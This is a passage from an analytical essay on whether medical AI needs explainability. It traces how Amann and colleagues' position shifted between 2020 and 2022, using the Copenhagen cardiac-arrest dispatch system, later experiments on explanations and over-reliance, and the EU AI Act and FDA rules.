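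The probability would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts marked 30% turn out to be arrests. A neural network's raw output is often overconfident, but developers can correct it using the outcomes of past calls. Suppose after this correction, 80 of every 100 alerts showed 8% and the other 20 showed 57%. About 18 of the 100 would still be right, as in the trial, but the dispatcher could ask one more question after an 8% alert and prepare to start CPR instructions after a 57% alert.

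A system can support a decision without explaining its output. A probability, for example, would help the dispatcher decide how much weight to give an alert, even though it does not show how the system arrived at its output.

Explanations could still be useful alongside a calibrated probability. The Copenhagen model may be unable to separate its alerts this sharply, and if nearly all of them showed about 18%, an informed dispatcher would learn nothing new from the number. Calibration also holds only on average, for calls like those in the past data. If a caller has a heavy dialect, the number may be badly wrong, and the dispatcher could discover that the software had misrecognized the speech by seeing a highlighted word that the caller never said.

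A system can also return an inconclusive result. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a tool for diagnosing ADHD in adults that combines a model trained on patient data with rules based on medical expertise. It gives a positive or negative answer only when the model and the rules agree, and otherwise refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. It shows no confidence score. Hildt, who also helped assess the Copenhagen system, considers the inconclusive result crucial to the tool's clinical value. Hildt agrees with Amann and colleagues that the Copenhagen dispatchers could only choose whether to rely on their system, and stresses that no empirical study has investigated why they did not comply with it.

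### The conclusions

Amann and colleagues call the debate "too theoretical" and conclude that the value of explainability depends on five questions:

- Is it technically feasible to explain this system's output?
- If it uses an explanation algorithm, how well has anyone validated the explanations?
- What is the setting like, for example how quickly must people decide?
- Is the decision meant to be algorithm-based, algorithm-driven or algorithm-determined?
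- Who will use the system?

The paper does not say how to weigh the answers, or which answers would make explanations unnecessary. It does not list severity of harm, though that could count as part of the setting. The Data Ethics Commission's requirements, by contrast, depend on how likely and how severe the harm could be.

The question about the system's role is also circular, because Amann and colleagues say both that the need for explanations depends on the role and that explanations determine the role. They hint at a solution, which is to decide first what kind of tool would serve patients best and then ask whether that tool needs explanations.

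Amann and colleagues' strongest statement in favour of explainability is conditional. They say there would be "no valid argument" against including explanations for a black box if sound, well-validated ones that users could easily grasp were readily available. If "well-validated" means that the explanations reflect the model accurately, the claim is open to dispute, because an accurate explanation can still distract a dispatcher who has only seconds to act. They also cite evidence that a transparent model can give users too much to process and make them worse at noticing its errors. If "well-validated" means that the explanations demonstrably help users, almost nobody would disagree. Either way, the claim doesn't show that explanations should be required.

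They therefore warn against laws that would require explainability and against bans on certain types of algorithm. They would rather change how regulators approve medical devices. The existing process suits products that rarely change, but developers may need to retrain an AI system and amend it quickly after feedback from clinics. They also insist that explanations must not be an excuse to skip clinical validation.

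Finally, Amann et al. call for an international workshop to write a white paper defining the field's terms. They worry that without shared definitions, a company might add an explanation algorithm to a black box because European guidelines ask for "explicability", and later find that regulators accept only interpretable algorithms. They also expect the law to eventually require some forms of explainability. That expectation is consistent with their warning only if such rules apply to particular kinds of system and not to all medical AI.

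### What changed after 2020

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Is explainability necessary? | Yes, for clinical decision support in general | Depends on the system (dropped) |
| Is good performance enough? | Only where explanation is impossible | It could justify a black box, but users may not trust it (qualified) |
| Explanation algorithms | Likely to have some value | Useful only if sound, validated and easy to grasp (qualified) |
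| Disagreement with a black box | Doctors cannot tell whether to defer | The same, now called an epistemic gap (kept and extended) |
| Clinical validation | Needed alongside explainability | The same (kept) |
| What varies from case to case? | The level of explanation, with use and risk | Whether explanation adds value at all (extended) |
| Law | Strong need for explainability; more precise rules expected | No general mandate and no bans (qualified) |
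| Consent and shared decisions | Central to the ethical argument | Not tested |

Amann and colleagues had already let the level of explanation vary in 2020, so their position changed less than the titles suggest. In 2022 they dropped the minimum that every system had to meet.

They did not present this as a change of mind. In their 2022 review of the debate, they write that "some authors even argue" that explainability is a normative requirement, and cite their own 2020 paper as the source. They do not say which of that paper's arguments they now reject.

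The Copenhagen case does not refute the earlier position. Amann and colleagues found that the system needed explanations to count as decision support, so it is hardly an example of a system that can do without them. A single system also cannot show that the need varies, since that takes at least two systems with different needs. Amann and colleagues retreated more because of doubts that Rudin and Babic and colleagues had already raised about whether sound explanations are available for neural networks than because of this case.

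Hildt's comparison of four systems provides better support. In one study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers used LIME to explain three neural networks that classified brain scans, and it highlighted partly different brain regions for each. Doctors would have to judge from their own medical knowledge whether such an explanation meant anything. But Hildt considers a verdict without reasons "utterly unacceptable" for an experimental tool that advises on moral questions in treatment. Hildt concludes that the role of explainability varies considerably with the tool and its use, but adds that there is little empirical data on the effects of explainability.

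The cardiac arrest case also cannot test the 2020 arguments about patients. The patient is unconscious, the caller is a bystander, and dispatchers usually don't have to explain their decisions to anyone. There is no time to obtain informed consent or to discuss which treatment fits the patient's values. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that other systems have more than one audience, and that a doctor may have to translate an explanation for patients or colleagues. The case neither strengthens nor weakens the 2020 arguments from consent and shared decisions for software that helps a patient choose between cancer treatments.

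## Have later experiments and laws borne the paper out?

Later experiments give some support to the idea that explanations help people use AI advice, but little evidence that they help people catch its errors. Amann and colleagues' argument depends more on catching errors, because in their scenario dispatchers use the explanations to filter out false alarms. The law fits their argument better, since neither the European Union nor the United States has made explainability a general requirement for medical AI.

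### The apartment experiments

Amann and colleagues cited evidence against their assumption. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 laypeople to estimate New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model, which adds a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

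In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better by accepting the model's price.

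The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this mistaken price than those who saw a black box, even though their screens showed the amount per bathroom. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

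Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had too much to take in. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the transparent model's disadvantage nearly disappeared among participants who read a note saying that an apartment was unusual.

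The third experiment is closer to dispatchers' situation, because they have usually begun to form a view of the patient before an alert appears. The note in the fourth experiment resembles a safeguard that Amann and colleagues proposed for the black-box version, a warning when the software encounters speech it recognises poorly. Such a warning does not need to explain the alert.

The participants were not experts, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also saw an interpretable model, the kind Rudin recommends, rather than a black box with an explanation algorithm. Three highlighted words would be quicker to read than eight coefficients, so a dispatcher might be less overloaded. But the experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still miss its mistakes.

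### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

A trial published in JAMA in 2023, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, tested this with a deliberately biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with predictions from the biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model.

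The clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.2 points that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with heatmaps giving a benefit of up to 7 points, but the best estimate is that they undid only about a fifth of the drop in accuracy caused by the biased model.

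Some heatmaps showed that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In 2020, Amann and Madai hoped that doctors would use explanations to spot this kind of error. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, which is harder when it is a patch of colour on an X-ray without a written reason.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each worked through 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. One group worked alone, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, which newer models had surpassed by the time the article appeared. Of those three, one group saw a brief answer, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses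 with short justifications, and one saw a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read brief answers. Those who read the list were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the arguments helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 supports this when the arguments are compared with the list, but not when they are compared with the brief answers.

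| What GPT-4 got right | Brief answer | List of five (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis only | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Explanation only | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Neither | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had read a full argument agreed with it about as often as those who had read a brief answer. When its diagnosis was right, they agreed just as often whether the argument was flawed or sound. This does not prove that they ignored the reasoning, because many of them may have reached the correct diagnosis on their own. But if they had been judging the diagnosis by the argument, a flawed argument should have stopped some of them from agreeing.

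Part of the gain also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step and in 15 when it answered briefly. When Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step arguments had no significant effect. But that analysis left out the cases where AI support made the most difference, and a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still showed a benefit from them. The result for the list is harder to dismiss. Radiologists adopted the list's first diagnosis in most of the cases where it was wrong, so adding justifications can make people less critical.

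In other studies, the prediction helped much more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also marked the areas that had influenced the prediction, but this last gain was not significant. The reviewers judged that fewer than one in six of the studies they included had a low risk of bias, so there is little strong evidence for or against explanations.

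*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, includes a study that does favour explanations. Clinicians who saw explanations scored higher on a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The score could have risen even if they got no better at rejecting errors. The reviewers also list this study among three in which they found over-reliance or a related bias.

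### Trust and time

Amann and colleagues expected explanations to make dispatchers trust the system more, but in practice the effect on trust is hard to predict. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became surer of some estimates and less sure of others, which may mean that they were using the explanations to judge individual predictions.

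One experiment tested highlighted text, the format Amann and colleagues imagined for the dispatchers. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with a conversational AI that presented its reasons in several formats. They trusted highlighted text most, and more of them preferred it than any other format. The format had no significant effect on their accuracy, although a study of 22 people could easily miss a moderate effect. If highlighting raised dispatchers' trust without improving their judgement, they would act on more alerts, both true and false.

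Patients might still benefit from that, but the service could get the same result by telling dispatchers to act on alerts more often, without building any explanations.

Training might also do more for trust than explanations would. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing attitudes towards AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations. The teaching module that Amann and colleagues proposed for the black-box version could address those attitudes before dispatchers saw any alerts. The review also found that wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in 9 of 10 studies, so the module would also have to teach dispatchers when to distrust the system.

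None of these experiments recreated an emergency call. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. Their step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words, which take about 45 seconds to read, roughly twice as long as Copenhagen's dispatchers took on average to recognise an arrest after an alert. Highlighted words are much quicker to read, but the dispatcher would have to read them while listening to a frightened caller.

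Some clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a 2025 study about software that reads heart tracings, doubted that they would look at an explanation in an emergency. They said they would have no time to reason about the computer's output. One said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less."

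Interviews are weak evidence about what would help, because people misjudge how explanations affect them. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues on how doctors prescribe. AI advice strongly influenced the doctors' prescriptions, and adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' reports of how much the explanations had influenced them were unrelated to the actual influence.

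The timing of advice may matter too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. The third apartment experiment suggests that people catch more errors if they form their own view first. For dispatchers, an early alert might therefore be more useful but also more likely to mislead. An experiment with simulated calls could test this by varying when the alert appears and whether it comes with highlighted words.

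### Responses from ethicists

These findings fit the paper's conclusion better than its scenario with explanations. The effects vary with the format, the task and the user, which is a reason to assess each system individually.

Hildt takes this approach and thinks it is worth testing whether explanations would make the Copenhagen dispatchers more willing to follow the system. Hildt also points out that many authors expect people under time pressure to rely too heavily on a black box, but the Copenhagen dispatchers seemed to do the opposite. Hildt suggests that they may have doubted the system's validation or mistrusted AI in general, and that alerts were easy to ignore because they came on so few calls.

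Hildt is inconsistent about the cause, writing first that the lack of explanations "could have" played an essential role and later that it "seems to have" done so. Since Hildt gives no new evidence between the two passages, the more cautious "could have" is better.

Hildt also suggests that the need for explanations may be greatest when a tool is new and may fall once it has a good record, especially if the risks are low. The paper's five questions leave this out. If so, an assessment would need repeating as the record grows. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), one nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for COPD. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. A hospital might therefore want to show explanations to only some users of a system.

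Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They object that many arguments for explainability assume that black-box software makes the decision itself, or that the clinician has no other information. The objection also applies to Amann and colleagues, because the dispatchers always had information besides the alert.

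Giorgetti and colleagues argue that doctors need explanations even if these don't change their decisions, because evidence-based medicine requires doctors to be able to check that a recommendation correctly applies the guidelines and the research. Courts may also judge doctors by that standard. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can meet it by examining how developers built and tested a black box, much as they would examine a drug trial, and by checking whether their patient resembles the people in the training data. Blackman and Veerapen's answer is more convincing for the Copenhagen system, because the model learned from past calls and does not apply guidelines, so highlighted words could not show that an alert followed them.

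Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient, while explanations of what causes a disease matter because they improve care for future patients. But they insist that users know exactly what the software predicts. Prediction models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have used 44 different definitions of the condition. An explanation algorithm could show a doctor every factor behind a warning, and the doctor could still not know which definition the model used or what to do about the warning. Clear documentation would solve that problem.

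### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not impose the general duty that Amann and colleagues warned against. Article 13 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them. The instructions for these systems must include information relevant to explaining the output. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the Act prescribes no particular technique, such as heatmaps or SHAP. Users must receive enough information to interpret the output, understand the system's limits and oversee it.

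Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires less than explainability as the paper uses the term. A developer could probably meet much of it with good documentation of how the system works in general, without giving a reason for each alert. Article 14, which requires human oversight, may demand more. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that real oversight needs some degree of explainability. If oversight only means that a person can disregard the output, the Copenhagen dispatchers already had it. If it means that a person can tell when to disregard the output, explanations may not be enough, because in the experiments they have not reliably given people that ability.

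Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. People affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role. Giorgetti and colleagues stress that this right does not extend to how the system works or why it produced its output. They add that it covers only a limited list of uses, which excludes most medical AI, including medical devices with an AI component.

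The Copenhagen system may be an exception, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates emergency calls. But Article 86 would not help the dispatcher, because the right belongs to the person affected, who could use it only after the call. The service could answer by describing the alert, the dispatcher's repeated question about the patient's breathing, and the dispatcher's decision.

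In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further in its guidance. Malcom and Smith report that it called on developers to make the logic of their models transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. This resembles the explanation of individual outputs that Amann and colleagues had in mind, but its legal role is limited to helping determine whether software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software, on the condition, among others, that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on the software. A black box that fails this condition is not banned, but it loses the exemption and the FDA can regulate it as a device.

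A dispatcher has only seconds to act on a cardiac arrest alert, which leaves little time for an independent review. Highlighted words would therefore be unlikely to qualify such a system for the exemption. With or without them, its developer would have to show the FDA that the system was safe and effective.

Both legal systems thus leave room for black boxes, as Amann and colleagues wanted. Because the AI Act prescribes no method, it also reduces the risk of a company choosing one that regulators later reject, but it does not specify how much explanation is enough. Giorgetti and colleagues attribute this gap to doubts about how useful explanations are and a lack of agreement on what they should contain.
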